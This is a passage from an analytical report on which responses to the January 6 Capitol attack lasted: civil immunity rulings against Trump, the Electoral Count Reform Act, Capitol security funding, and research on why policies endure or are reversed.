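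A Texas judge threw out the bar's disciplinary case against Powell in 2023, partly because the bar had mislabelled its exhibits, and an appeals court upheld the decision. But New York disbarred Chesebro in 2025 because he had pleaded guilty in Georgia, and his disbarment has lasted even though the prosecution there failed.

### The suits against Trump

In February 2021 Bennie Thompson sued Trump, Giuliani, the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers under the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which bars conspiracies to stop officials from doing their duties. Thompson withdrew when he became chairman of the select committee, and former Representative Barbara Lee now leads the suit. Other members of Congress and police officers also sued, including eight Capitol Police officers represented by the law firm Selendy Gay (2026). Judge Mehta is handling eight such lawsuits.

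A president is immune from damages suits over official acts, even illegal ones. In *Blassingame v. Trump*, a suit brought by two Capitol Police officers, a federal appeals court held in December 2023 that this immunity does not cover what a president does as a candidate. The court reasoned that a president's efforts to stay in office are not official acts, because the presidency has no institutional interest in who holds it next.

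Judges applying *Blassingame* look at how an event was set up. They ask, for example, whether government employees organised it and public money paid for it. If the answer is unclear, the president gets immunity.

Mehta applied this test on March 31, 2026, after nearly a year of evidence-gathering. He ruled that Trump's speech at the Ellipse was not an official act, and neither were many of his posts that day. *Trump isn't immune from civil claims* (Kunzelman, 2026) notes that Trump kept his immunity for his remarks in the Rose Garden during the riot and for his dealings with the Justice Department. The ruling is not final, since Trump can raise immunity again at trial.

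The Justice Department had also tried to protect Trump through the Westfall Act, which lets the attorney general certify that a federal employee was acting within the scope of his job. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant. This would have ended the injury claims, because nobody had filed the notice required before suing the government. Mehta rejected the certification, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that acts outside a president's official responsibilities were also outside the scope of his employment.

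Trump also argues that the speech was protected political expression. His lawyers compared him to a rapper who tells a crowd to "fight like hell" and is then blamed when fans attack the concession stands. Mehta replied that the comparison left out the weeks Trump had spent telling the crowd that someone had stolen from them before he sent them to where the supposed thieves were at work. Mehta still thought the question close enough to let Trump appeal it before trial.

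Mehta classified Trump's 2:24 p.m. tweet attacking Pence as official because Trump sent it just after White House aides had urged him to calm the riot. The plaintiffs objected that by this logic even a poker game would become official if an aide had advised against it. According to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026), Mehta stood by his decision in July but let the plaintiffs appeal. The plaintiffs have the better argument, since an aide's advice does not change what the president did after hearing it.

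In June Mehta paused most of the lawsuits while Trump appealed (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Wins Delay to Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Bid for Immunity*, 2026). In early September the Justice Department told the appeals court that Trump had been performing one of his "most important functions" when he spoke at the Ellipse (Law360, *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*). The first immunity appeal took 22 months, and a second of the same length would last into 2028.

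### Money already won

Suits against less powerful defendants have moved faster. In June 2025 a jury ordered David Walls-Kaufman, a rioter, to pay $500,000 for assaulting Jeffrey Smith, a police officer who killed himself nine days after the attack. The judge did not let the jury consider whether the assault had caused Smith's death. Trump had pardoned Walls-Kaufman for a misdemeanour, but the pardon did not protect him from the civil suit, which Smith's widow had brought.

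In 2023, the Metropolitan African Methodist Episcopal Church in Washington won a default judgment of about $1 million against the Proud Boys and several of their leaders, who had stopped responding to the court. The suit concerned a December 2020 rally where members tore down the church's Black Lives Matter sign, not the Capitol attack. The defendants did not pay, and in February 2025, two weeks after Trump pardoned Tarrio, a judge gave the church the rights to the Proud Boys' name. The group now legally needs the church's permission to sell merchandise under that name.

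The largest award was against Giuliani. In December 2023 a jury ordered him to pay about $148 million to Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two Georgia election workers he had falsely accused of fraud. The award was hard to collect, as was the judgment against the Proud Boys. Giuliani settled in January 2025 for an undisclosed amount and kept his homes.

### Why discipline lasted better than prosecution

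The standard of proof is part of the reason. The California bar needed "clear and convincing evidence" that Eastman had been dishonest, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it had his own writings. Prosecutors in Michigan and Nevada had to show what party volunteers were thinking when they signed a document someone else had written.

The bar's lawyers also did not have to run for office or persuade a jury to take away a licence. State prosecutors had to get through grand juries, local judges, appeals and their own elections, and an error at any stage could end the case. Willis's choice of prosecutor and the missing statute in Arizona were mistakes that any defendant could have exploited, even one without Trump's political power.

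Because the cases were spread across many independent authorities, Trump could not cancel them all at once. His administration had to challenge Clark's discipline in one court and defend Trump's speech in another, and needed judges to agree each time. But this independence protected only cases that were sound enough to survive on their own, and the surviving penalties are modest. Disbarment keeps Giuliani and Eastman from representing clients, but not from advising politicians. Clark took a senior White House job in 2025 while the bar was still trying to disbar him.

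## The Electoral Count Reform Act and security at the Capitol

Congress also tried to make another January 6 harder to carry out. It spent heavily on protecting the Capitol from 2021 and rewrote the rules for counting electoral votes in December 2022. Both changes were still in place in December 2026, but no losing candidate determined to stay in power had yet tested either one.

### The 1887 act and its gaps

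The old rules were a response to the election of 1876, when rival officials in three Southern states sent Congress competing sets of electoral votes. The Constitution did not specify which set to count. A special commission decided the presidency by a single vote, and Congress then took ten years to agree on rules for future disputes. Muller (2022), an election law professor, told a Senate committee in *The Electoral Count Act* that a Republican Senate and a Democratic House compromised in 1887.

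The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral Count Act and Presidential Elections* (2022) explains how the 1887 act worked. Under its "safe harbor" provision, Congress had to treat a state's result as conclusive if the state settled its election disputes at least six days before the electors met. States that missed the date faced no penalty, and governors only had to certify their electors "as soon as practicable." If Congress received more than one slate from a state and the two chambers disagreed, Congress counted the slate certified by the governor. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the act had no rule for cases in which a governor and a secretary of state certified different slates.

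Trump's allies tried to use several gaps in this act, a related law from 1845 and the Constitution:

- The 1845 law let a legislature decide how to appoint electors after election day if the state had "failed to make a choice." It did not define failure, so some of Trump's supporters suggested that legislatures could declare an election failed and pick the electors themselves.
- The 1887 act allowed for rival slates, which gave Trump's would-be electors a reason to create some.
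- Neither the act nor the Constitution expressly denied the vice president the power to reject votes.
- One senator and one representative could stop the count for up to two hours for each state they objected to.
- Nobody knew for certain how many votes made a majority if Congress excluded some of them.

John Eastman's plan for Pence depended heavily on that last gap. The seven states with alternative slates had 84 electoral votes. If Pence had set them aside, 454 would have remained, and Trump's 232 would have exceeded the 228 needed for a majority. If a majority had still meant 270 of 538, neither candidate would have reached it, and the House would have chosen the president with one vote per state delegation. Republicans controlled most delegations.

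The law left less doubt about the vice president's role than Trump claimed. The Twelfth Amendment directs the president of the Senate to open the certificates, "and the votes shall then be counted." Muller argued that the change of wording in mid-sentence makes it unlikely that the same person does both. He also noted that Congress had appointed members called tellers to count the votes since 1793, eleven years before the states ratified the amendment. At that time the vice president was the runner-up in the previous presidential election, so it would have been odd to trust him to decide the next one.

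In January 2022, Trump said that talks on reforming the Electoral Count Act proved Pence could have rejected votes. Greenberg (2022), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Trump falsely says Electoral Count Act talks prove he was right*, replied that people could consistently say Pence lacked the power and still want a clearer law. Congress often spells out a rule after someone has tried to get around it.

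### How the 2022 Act works in the states

The Electoral Count Reform Act sets fixed dates for most of the process. The 2028 dates below follow from its formula.

| Step | 2024 election | 2028 election |
|---|---|---|
| Voters choose electors | November 5, 2024 | November 7, 2028 |
| Governors' deadline to certify electors | December 11, 2024 | December 13, 2028 |
| Electors vote | December 17, 2024 | December 19, 2028 |
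| Congress counts the votes | January 6, 2025 | January 6, 2029 |

Each state must appoint its electors on election day, under laws it enacted before that day. The 2022 Act repealed the 1845 provision on failed elections. A state can now extend voting only if "extraordinary and catastrophic" events make this necessary and its existing laws allow it. Muller cited September 11, 2001, when New York was holding a primary election, as a reason to keep some exception. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2024) explains that claims of fraud do not qualify and that legislatures can no longer step in to appoint electors.

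The governor must then certify the electors at least six days before they vote, unless state law gave the job to another official before election day. The certificate must carry the state's seal and a security feature. The U.S. Code's *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022) requires Congress to treat the certificate as conclusive. If a state or federal court orders a different certificate before the day the electors meet, that one replaces the governor's.

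A presidential or vice-presidential candidate who believes a governor has broken federal law by issuing the wrong certificate, or none, can sue in a special federal court. The court has two appeals judges and one trial judge and sits in the district containing the state's capital. The losing side can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision directly, on a schedule meant to finish the case by the day before the electors vote. Voters and campaigns can still bring other election lawsuits in the usual courts. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2024 that no candidate had yet used the special court.

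### How the 2022 Act works in Congress

The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022) limits the vice president's role at the joint session to "solely ministerial duties," meaning tasks that involve no judgement, and bars the vice president from settling disputes over electors or their votes. Only votes from electors whom a state has properly certified go before Congress. Pence had already followed this practice in 2021. As he opened each state's votes, he announced that, on the advice of the parliamentarians, Congress's experts on procedure, it was the only return with a certificate from a state authority.

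Members can object on only two grounds:

1. The state did not lawfully certify the electors.
2. One or more electors' votes were not "regularly given."

The second phrase comes from the 1887 act, and Congress still has not defined it. Legal scholars generally read it as covering problems that arise after a state has appointed its electors, such as an elector who takes a bribe or votes on the wrong day. Members of Congress have used it far more loosely. In 2021 the objectors used it to challenge how states had run their elections, complaining that a court had extended Arizona's voter registration deadline and that Pennsylvania had used drop boxes for ballots.

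An objection to a state's electoral votes now needs the signatures of one-fifth of the senators and one-fifth of the representatives. If it has enough signatures, the chambers separate and debate it for up to two hours. The state's votes count unless both chambers then uphold the objection by majority vote.

The Act also settles part of the argument about how to calculate a majority. If Congress decides that a state did not lawfully certify its electors, they are subtracted from the total used to determine a majority. Protect Democracy thinks this makes it harder to send an election to the House by depriving the leading candidate of a majority. But excluding the same seven states on this ground in 2021 would have made Trump president outright, with 232 of 454 votes. The requirement that both chambers agree to an exclusion protects against that outcome.

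### Applying the new threshold to 2021

One-fifth of a full Senate is 20 senators, and one-fifth of a full House is 87 representatives. The information about the 2021 signatures comes from the Congressional Research Service's account of the session.

| | Needed now | Arizona: signed | Arizona: voted for | Pennsylvania: signed | Pennsylvania: voted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 20 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
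| Representatives | 87 | About 60 | 121 | 78 | 138 |

Neither objection would have reached a debate under the 2022 Act, which requires signatures from enough members of both chambers. Judging by the votes, both objections had enough support in the House but fell far short in the Senate.

Votes are a rough guide to how many signatures the objectors could have gathered. They needed only one signature from each chamber, so they had little reason to seek more. Some senators also changed their minds after the attack, which is partly why more of them signed the Arizona objection than voted for it. But only thirteen senators had announced beforehand that they would object, and even if all of them had signed, they would have been seven short of the twenty the Act would have required.

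Under the new threshold for objections, Congress could have finished the 2021 count before rioters entered the Capitol. The joint session opened at about 1 p.m., and rioters broke into the building at 2:13. The January 2025 count, which had no objections, took less than 40 minutes. At that pace, Pence would have declared Biden the winner before 2 p.m. The crowd was already fighting the police by then and might have broken in anyway, but too late to stop the count.

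The threshold is less useful against an organised party, because each major party normally has well over 20 senators and 87 representatives. Muller thought the 1969 objection to an elector who voted for George Wallace instead of Richard Nixon would probably have met it. The threshold would have blocked the 2005 objection to Ohio's votes, which only one senator and 31 representatives supported.

### How Congress passed it

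Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who had voted to convict Trump, and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, led the negotiations. They introduced their bill on July 20, 2022, with 14 other senators. Nine of the 16 sponsors were Republicans, including Lindsey Graham.

In September the House voted 229 to 203 for a stricter bill by Liz Cheney and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the select committee. It would have required a third of each chamber to sign an objection. Eight of the nine Republicans who voted for it had voted to impeach Trump, and all nine were about to leave Congress. Six days after the House vote, the Senate's rules committee approved the Collins bill by 14 to 1. The only vote against it came from Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the Arizona objection in the Senate.

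The Collins bill's sponsors attached it to a spending package that Congress had to pass to keep the government open, and neither chamber voted on the bill by itself. Biden signed the package on December 29. Ballotpedia's *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022* records that the package passed the Senate 68 to 29 and the House 225 to 201. Eighteen Republican senators and nine Republican representatives voted for it.

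These totals are a poor measure of support for the reform. Many Republicans objected to the spending, and the one Democrat who voted no, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had reasons unrelated to electoral votes. The committee vote is better evidence of bipartisan support, at least in the Senate. The timing also mattered because Republicans took control of the House five days after Biden signed the Act.

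### The January 2025 count

The first count under the new rules, on January 6, 2025, went smoothly, with no objections. Vice President Kamala Harris presided as Congress certified her loss to Donald Trump, 312 electoral votes to 226, according to CBS News' *Congress certifies Trump's 2024 election victory, 4 years after Capitol attack*.

This was an easy test because Harris had conceded and nobody was pressing her to reject votes. The threshold for objections was not what prevented them either, since the Democrats had 47 senators and 215 representatives, enough to force a debate. They could have argued that votes for Trump were not "regularly given". Protect Democracy's examples of such votes include those for an ineligible candidate, and some lawyers still thought that Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment disqualified him. Such an objection would have failed because Republicans controlled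 both chambers.

No serious attempt to repeal or weaken the Act emerged in 2025 or 2026. The one-fifth threshold was still in the law in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Counting Electoral Votes in Congress*. Since returning to office, Trump has concentrated on changing who can vote and how, for example by pressing Congress to require proof of citizenship for voter registration.

### Where the Act could fail

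The most basic doubt is whether Congress can write binding rules for a later joint session. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a House elected in 2028 might claim that it does not have to follow procedures from 2022. Soon after the disputed election of 2000, Kesavan argued in *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional* that the core of the 1887 act was unconstitutional. Eastman made a similar claim in his advice to Trump.

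Muller replied that Congress had followed the 1887 act for 135 years without difficulty. Shortly before each count, the two chambers pass a resolution adopting the same procedures. LegiScan's *US SCR2* (2025) records that they did so without objection on January 3, 2025. The rules work when both chambers want them to, but this does not show that anyone could enforce them against a majority that refused, and a court might hesitate to tell Congress how to count.

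The parts of the Act that apply to the states have a firmer legal basis, because the Constitution lets Congress decide when states choose their electors. They would also remain in force if a court struck down the rules for the joint session, because the Act provides that if any part is unconstitutional, the rest still applies.

A party that controlled both chambers could also misuse the phrase "regularly given." Eisen, a lawyer who testified at the same hearing as Muller, wanted Congress to replace such "undefined and malleable terms" for that reason. Muller thought a longer list of permitted objections would create new arguments and might not restrain anyone prepared to ignore the law. He is probably right about members acting in bad faith, but a definition would have helped those who were unsure and made it easier for them to resist pressure from their party.

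The next count is on January 6, 2029, and JD Vance is due to preside. In February 2024 he said that if he had been vice president in 2021, he would have told several states to send multiple slates of electors for Congress to debate. The Act now rules that out, and the newly elected Congress could overrule him if he tried.

### Refusals and false certificates

The Act relies on local and state officials to report the true result. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and Muller noted that the dispute took about 48 hours. Two commissioners then complied. The third was Couy Griffin, whom a judge removed from office that September for his part in the Capitol attack.

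Courts have also forced certification elsewhere. In 2024 Georgia's election board tried to let county officials make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying results, which critics feared would become an excuse for delay. A judge blocked the rule before the presidential election, and the state's supreme court struck it down in June 2025.

*State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that states must update their own election laws for the Act to succeed. Arizona had to do so quickly because it had made recounts more common, and county officials warned that a statewide recount in 2024 could run past the federal deadline. The legislature shortened the timetable that February.

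A governor who certifies the wrong candidate is a harder problem than a county that refuses to certify. Democracy Docket's *Reforms to the Electoral Count Act Miss the Mark* warned in 2022 that making the governor's certificate "conclusive" could lock in a false result. It cited Kari Lake in Arizona and Doug Mastriano in Pennsylvania, candidates for governor who had promoted Trump's fraud claims and who both lost that November.

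Muller answered that the word "conclusive" had been in the law since 1887 and that no court had read it as taking away judges' power to review an election. The final text also addresses much of the criticism, because it makes the certificate conclusive only in Congress and gives priority to court orders.

It is harder to dismiss Eisen's complaint that the six days between the governors' deadline and the electors' vote were too few for a federal lawsuit. Muller replied that most states finish much earlier. Delaware, for example, certified its 2020 electors 26 days before they voted. But a governor who meant to cheat would have good reason to wait until the last day. The Otero County case suggests that the courts could still rule in time if the only question was whether the governor had ignored a finished count. A dispute about which ballots were valid would take longer.

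The deadlines also make it harder to correct an honest mistake. Hawaii's 1960 recount, which Kennedy won, ended only in late December, after the electors had voted. Nixon, who was presiding over the joint session as vice president, suggested counting Kennedy's votes "without the intent of establishing a precedent." Under the 2022 Act, the state court's decision would have come too late to replace the certificate for Nixon's electors. Congress accepted some risk of a wrong result to give disputes a definite end.

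### Elections to Congress

The 2022 Act covers only presidential elections. Before the November 2026 midterms, some commentators feared that Republicans would try to keep control of the House by refusing to seat Democrats who had won. The Cato Institute (2026) named the retired conservative judge J. Michael Luttig and the columnist David French among them.

The old House ends at noon on January 3. Until the new members elect a speaker, an unelected official called the clerk presides and draws up the list of people who can vote. *Can the Midterms Be 'Stolen' On Jan. 3* (Roberts, 2026) describes how a "rogue clerk" might abuse this power. The outgoing speaker would first replace the clerk with an ally. If Democrats had won by 220 to 215, the ally could list three losing Republicans in place of three Democrats, giving Republicans a 218 to 217 majority. Leaving the three seats empty would not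 be enough, because Democrats would still lead by 217 to 215.

Roberts thought the plan would probably fail. A Civil War law requires the clerk to list those whose state credentials show they won, and courts can order officials to perform duties that involve no discretion. Judges usually stay out of disputes over House seats because the Constitution makes the House the judge of its own elections. But the clerk is not a member, and when the clerk makes the list there is no House yet to judge. In 1863 the clerk, Emerson Etheridge, left 16 Republicans off the list, but his allies could not find a majority to support him.

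Dorf on Law's *Could Mike Johnson Foil a Democratic House Victory* (2026) was less confident about the courts. A judge might move too slowly, or the Supreme Court might suspend an order, which would give Republicans time to elect a speaker. They could then exclude the missing Democrats by a House vote. Roberts agreed that courts would be unlikely to intervene after that point if the result was in dispute.

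The size of the Democrats' victory has made the plan impractical for January 2027. If they hold 260 seats to the Republicans' 175, a clerk could produce a Republican majority only by replacing 43 Democratic winners with losing Republicans or by leaving 86 Democratic seats empty. A closer election could make the plan practical again.

A broader idea is that the House could refuse to seat members because it disapproves of their states' election laws. The Heritage Foundation's *No SAVE Act?*, a commentary from a conservative research institute, argued that Congress could "deny representation" to states that do not require voters to show identification. *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) is a serious obstacle because the Supreme Court held in that case that the House cannot exclude a properly elected member who meets the Constitution's requirements for age, citizenship and residence.

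### Paying for a safer Capitol

By the summer of 2021 the Capitol Police were close to running out of money for salaries because of overtime after the attack. In May the House had passed a $1.9 billion security bill, 213 to 212, which included $200 million for a permanent National Guard force to respond quickly to trouble in Washington. The Senate dropped that force, and in July both chambers passed a $2.1 billion version, 98 to 0 in the Senate and 416 to 11 in the House.

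Only about half of the $2.1 billion was for the Capitol. Most of the rest paid to bring Afghans who had worked with American forces to the United States. More than half of the security money, about $521 million, repaid the National Guard for the cost of its deployment after the attack. Another $300 million went to stronger windows and doors and new cameras, and $71 million went to the Capitol Police.

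The lasting change was in the regular budget of the Capitol Police, which has grown by about 65 percent since the year of the attack:

| Fiscal year | Approximate budget |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $516 million |
| 2022 | $603 million |
| 2023 | $735 million |
| 2024 | $792 million |
| 2025 | $806 million |
| 2026 | $852 million |

The number of officers grew more slowly. The force had a little over 1,800 sworn officers at the time of the attack and lost more than 130 in the following year. In early 2022 its chief, Tom Manger, said it was about 400 officers short. It then set out to hire about 280 officers a year and had more than 2,000 by the end of 2024. Many of the recruits only replaced people who were leaving.

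January 6 explains only part of this spending. The Capitol Police investigated about 9,500 threats and other worrying statements against members of Congress, their families and staff in 2024, and nearly 15,000 in 2025. The murders of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 frightened politicians in both parties. Republicans who want to forget the attack still need police protection, which has helped keep the budget growing under both parties. The force also answers to Congress, and the president has no direct control over it.

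The Capitol Police had problems besides money. Their inspector general, Michael Bolton, found that officers had lacked training, that some riot shields had shattered because the force had stored them badly, and that intelligence warnings had not reached the officers who needed them. Bolton made just over 100 recommendations, but he told a Senate hearing in December 2021 that the force had completed only 30. By 2024 its leaders said they had completed nearly all of them, though a completed recommendation can mean either a new written policy or a change in how officers respond to a crowd.

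### Calling the National Guard

On January 6, Capitol Police chief Steven Sund needed the Capitol Police Board's approval to request the National Guard. The board's voting members are the chief security officers of the House and Senate and the official who manages the building. Sund testified that he first asked for approval at 1:09 p.m. and got it at 2:10. The House's security officer disputed the time of the first call.

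In December 2021 Congress passed a law that lets the Capitol Police chief request the National Guard in an emergency without the Capitol Police Board's approval. Both chambers passed it without opposition. By the account of Steven Sund, the chief during the attack, this power would have saved about an hour on January 6, but the troops took more than three hours to arrive after the board agreed.

Most of that delay took place at the Pentagon, and the new law does not let the chief give the Guard orders. A governor normally commands a state's National Guard, but the president commands Washington's through the secretary of defense. That month the Pentagon simplified its procedure by giving the secretary sole authority over urgent requests. Later secretaries can change that procedure without Congress. The House also voted in 2021 to give the city's mayor control of its Guard, but Congress left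 this out of the final defense bill. In August 2025 Trump used his control to send troops onto Washington's streets, and the city sued.

The 2021 law therefore helps most when the president wants to protect the Capitol. If a president wanted the count to fail, the Capitol Police chief could ask for troops and get none. The department would have to rely on its own officers and on police from Washington, Maryland and Virginia, who came to help in 2021.

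The security plan for the count has the same weakness. For January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security put the Secret Service in charge, as it does for inaugurations. Workers put up tall fences, and police from other cities and National Guard troops stood ready. A snowstorm hit Washington on the morning of the count, and no hostile crowd appeared. Trump's homeland security secretary will decide whether to arrange the same protection for January 2029.

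## Which responses lasted, and why

Some responses to January 6 ended within days, while others have lasted nearly six years. The table lists those that ended, from shortest to longest, then those still in force, with their durations measured to December 6, 2026.

| Response | Adopted | Reversed or ended | Days | Who could end it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's statement blaming Trump | January 13, 2021 | January 21, 2021 | 8 | McCarthy | His words in the Congressional Record |
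| Second impeachment | January 13, 2021 | February 13, 2021 | 31 | Just over a third of the Senate | The House's vote and the trial record |
| Colorado's ban on Trump under Section 3 | December 19, 2023 | March 4, 2024 | 76 | The Supreme Court | The evidence heard at trial |
| Corporate donation pauses | From January 10, 2021 | During 2021, for many | Under a year, for many | Each company | Little |
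| Smith's election case against Trump | August 1, 2023 | November 25, 2024 | 482 | The Justice Department, with a judge's permission | The first volume of his report |
| Bans by Twitter, Facebook and YouTube | January 7 to 12, 2021 | November 2022 to March 2023 | 680 to 794 | Each company | Nothing in force |
| State elector cases | July 2023 to June 2024 | Four of five, September 2025 to August 2026 | About 780 to 980 | State prosecutors and judges | Wisconsin's case |
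| Convictions of Oath Keepers and Proud Boys leaders | From November 29, 2022 | May 21, 2026 | Up to 1,269 | The president, or the Justice Department with the courts' permission | Time served and the trial record |
| Federal prosecution of participants | From January 2021 | January 20, 2025 | 1,475 from the attack | The president | Time served and court records |
| Damages suits against Trump | From February 16, 2021 | No | 2,119 | The courts | Suits awaiting trial |
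| Giuliani's loss of his New York law licence | June 24, 2021 | No | 1,991 | New York's courts | The whole penalty |
| Extra money for Capitol security | July 30, 2021 | No | 1,955 | Congress and the president | A larger police budget and a stronger building |
| Law on requesting the National Guard | December 22, 2021 | No | 1,810 | Congress and the president | The whole law |
| Bannon's contempt conviction | July 22, 2022 | No | 1,598 | The president, or the Justice Department with a judge's permission | The conviction and four months served |
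| Griffin's removal and ban from office | September 6, 2022 | No | 1,552 | Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress | The whole ban |
| Select committee's report | December 22, 2022 | No | 1,445 | Nobody | The whole report |
| Electoral Count Reform Act | December 29, 2022 | No | 1,438 | Congress and the president | The whole law |

Trump issued the pardons 1,475 days after the attack, and Mehta dismissed the last case 561 days later. The timing of the pardons reflects the electoral calendar more than any gradual loss of resolve. Prosecutors were still working on hundreds of cases in January 2025 and stopped because the presidency changed hands.

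Resistance from the courts also accounted for only a small part of the 561 days. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the Oath Keepers appeals sat for years without an opening brief because of repeated postponements. The Justice Department asked to vacate the convictions only on April 14, 2026, 449 days after the pardons. The appeals court agreed in 37 days, and Mehta, who demanded better reasons before he ruled, took another 75, so the two courts together delayed the department by less than four months.

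### Research on how long policies last

Political scientists have mostly studied how long policies last by counting changes to many laws and presidential orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) examined executive orders, a president's written instructions to the executive branch, that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It used survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and what makes it end sooner. The results supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on the later political climate.

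Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended her data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. They found that presidents never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had about an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

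Predictions about the prosecutions based on those averages in 2021 would have been badly wrong. Most executive orders deal with matters a new president has little reason to revisit, whereas Trump had campaigned on behalf of the defendants and was one himself. The outcome did fit the direction of the pattern, since a president of the other party ended a policy that mattered to his predecessor.

*Between Two Fires*, a study of changes to executive orders between 1955 and 2013, found that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing or united Congress and high public disapproval. This fits the different outcomes of the pardons and the payment fund, but not the decision to erase the Oath Keepers' and Proud Boys' convictions, which went ahead in the same months that the fund collapsed.

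*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines which significant acts of Congress later Congresses amended. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This casts doubt on the common view that bipartisan support makes a law last. A compromise can leave each side with something it wants to change later.

But the finding does not clearly count against the Electoral Count Reform Act. Maltzman and Shipan looked at divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. In December 2022, Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, although they needed Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Maltzman and Shipan also counted amendments that strengthened a law, so an amended law in their data had not necessarily failed.

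A law's risk of repeal rises for about a decade after a president signs it, according to research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead cited in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a policy research institute. By that measure, the Act is still too young to have reached its highest risk of repeal.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, compared reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, welfare and government purchasing to find out why some celebrated reforms last while others erode. He concluded that the lasting ones broke up the arrangements that had supported the old policy and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. An article from the IBM Center for The Business of Government cites a 1988 Medicare reform as a contrast. The reform charged elderly people premiums at once for benefits they would receive later,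 and their protests led to its repeal.

The prosecutions similarly imposed immediate losses on defendants and their families, while the benefit, a lower chance of another attack, was spread across the whole country and hard to see. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, call such effects self-undermining rather than self-reinforcing feedback. Capitol security is a good example of self-reinforcing feedback, because the police protect the members of Congress who vote on their budget.

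Patashnik's theory explains the 2022 Act less well. The Act has no organised group of beneficiaries and has survived so far mainly because nobody has had an urgent reason to attack it. Backlash also doesn't always succeed. Most of the 2010 Affordable Care Act is still law despite a decade-long campaign against it, which SoRelle (2025) mentions in *Countermobilization*, a review of Patashnik's later book.

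John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, described a cycle after financial crises that he called the "Regulatory Sine Curve." A crisis lets reformers pass a law, but hesitant implementation and weak enforcement follow, and legislators eventually cut the law back, according to *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). Coffee traced this cycle in detail through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Coffee (2018) wrote that American policy since 2012 had moved almost entirely towards deregulation.

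He says this happens because regulated firms keep paying attention after the public stops. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the industry, because limiting risk can also reduce lending and jobs.

The corporate donation pauses closely followed Coffee's pattern, although no law was involved. Meta's heavier penalties for Trump, which the company announced in January 2023 and dropped 18 months later, did too. The law requiring the police plaque was carried out hesitantly but not repealed. In the criminal cases, by contrast, prosecutors kept winning convictions for four years until one proclamation ended their work. The security budget kept rising, contrary to Coffee's pattern.

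### Four explanations

These studies and the table suggest four possible reasons a response lasts: many people must agree before anyone can end it, nobody powerful gains from ending it, both parties support it, or its effect is already complete.

How long a response lasted depended a good deal on how many people had to agree to undo it. McCarthy, the social media companies, the corporate donors and the president could each undo a response alone, and each did. Repealing the 2022 Act or lifting Griffin's ban would take much wider agreement, and both remain. Bannon's conviction is a partial exception, because Trump could pardon him at any time, but Bannon wants the conviction erased, which a pardon would not do.

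However, veto points protect only what happens when people fail to agree. A statute stays in force unless everyone with a veto agrees to remove it. A prosecution depends on a grand jury, judges, a trial jury and successive prosecutors, and almost any of them can stop it. The state elector cases involved many independent officials, and four of the five still collapsed. The Senate's two-thirds rule likewise protected Trump from conviction.

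A judge whose permission is required can also lack any real power to refuse it. In the Proud Boys case, Judge Timothy Kelly wrote that he knew of no appeals court that had upheld a refusal to dismiss charges when the defendant agreed to the dismissal (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum*, 2026).

Someone powerful stood to gain from most of the reversals. Trump gained from the end of his own case and from freeing people who had acted in his name. Social media companies gained from restoring his accounts because he was a likely nominee, and corporate donors wanted access to the members of Congress they had stopped donating to.

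But reversing a response takes power as well as motive. Trump would also benefit if the damages suits disappeared, and his Justice Department has tried twice to shield him from them, but they continue because judges control them. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency throughout 2025 and 2026, but they had little reason to weaken the 2022 Act. They had just won an election, and a looser counting law might have helped the Democrats next time. A politician who has lost an election and still holds office would have a much stronger motive to attack the law.

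It is harder to tell whether support from both parties made responses last, because the responses that had it also had other protections. The security money also served every senator, and repealing the Guard law would take another act of Congress. But the police plaque had support from both parties, and House leaders still held it up for three years. The select committee's report had the support of only two House Republicans and survives intact. Support from both parties probably helps most with measures that need money or effort every year.

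A completed effect is the best protection in the table, though it protects less than it might seem. Lowande and Poznansky classified about 41 percent of executive orders as having "immutable" results, which a later president cannot easily undo. Examples include selling public land and declassifying a document. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of the others, partly because revoking an order achieves less once the land has been sold. Joe Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the finished sections remained.

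A later government cannot undo prison time already served or a report already published. But clemency removed the most prison time from the people with the longest sentences, because they had the most left to serve. Bannon served all of his four months, while Rhodes had spent about three years in custody on an 18-year sentence when he received clemency. A government that expects a hostile successor can therefore rely much more on a short penalty than on a long one.

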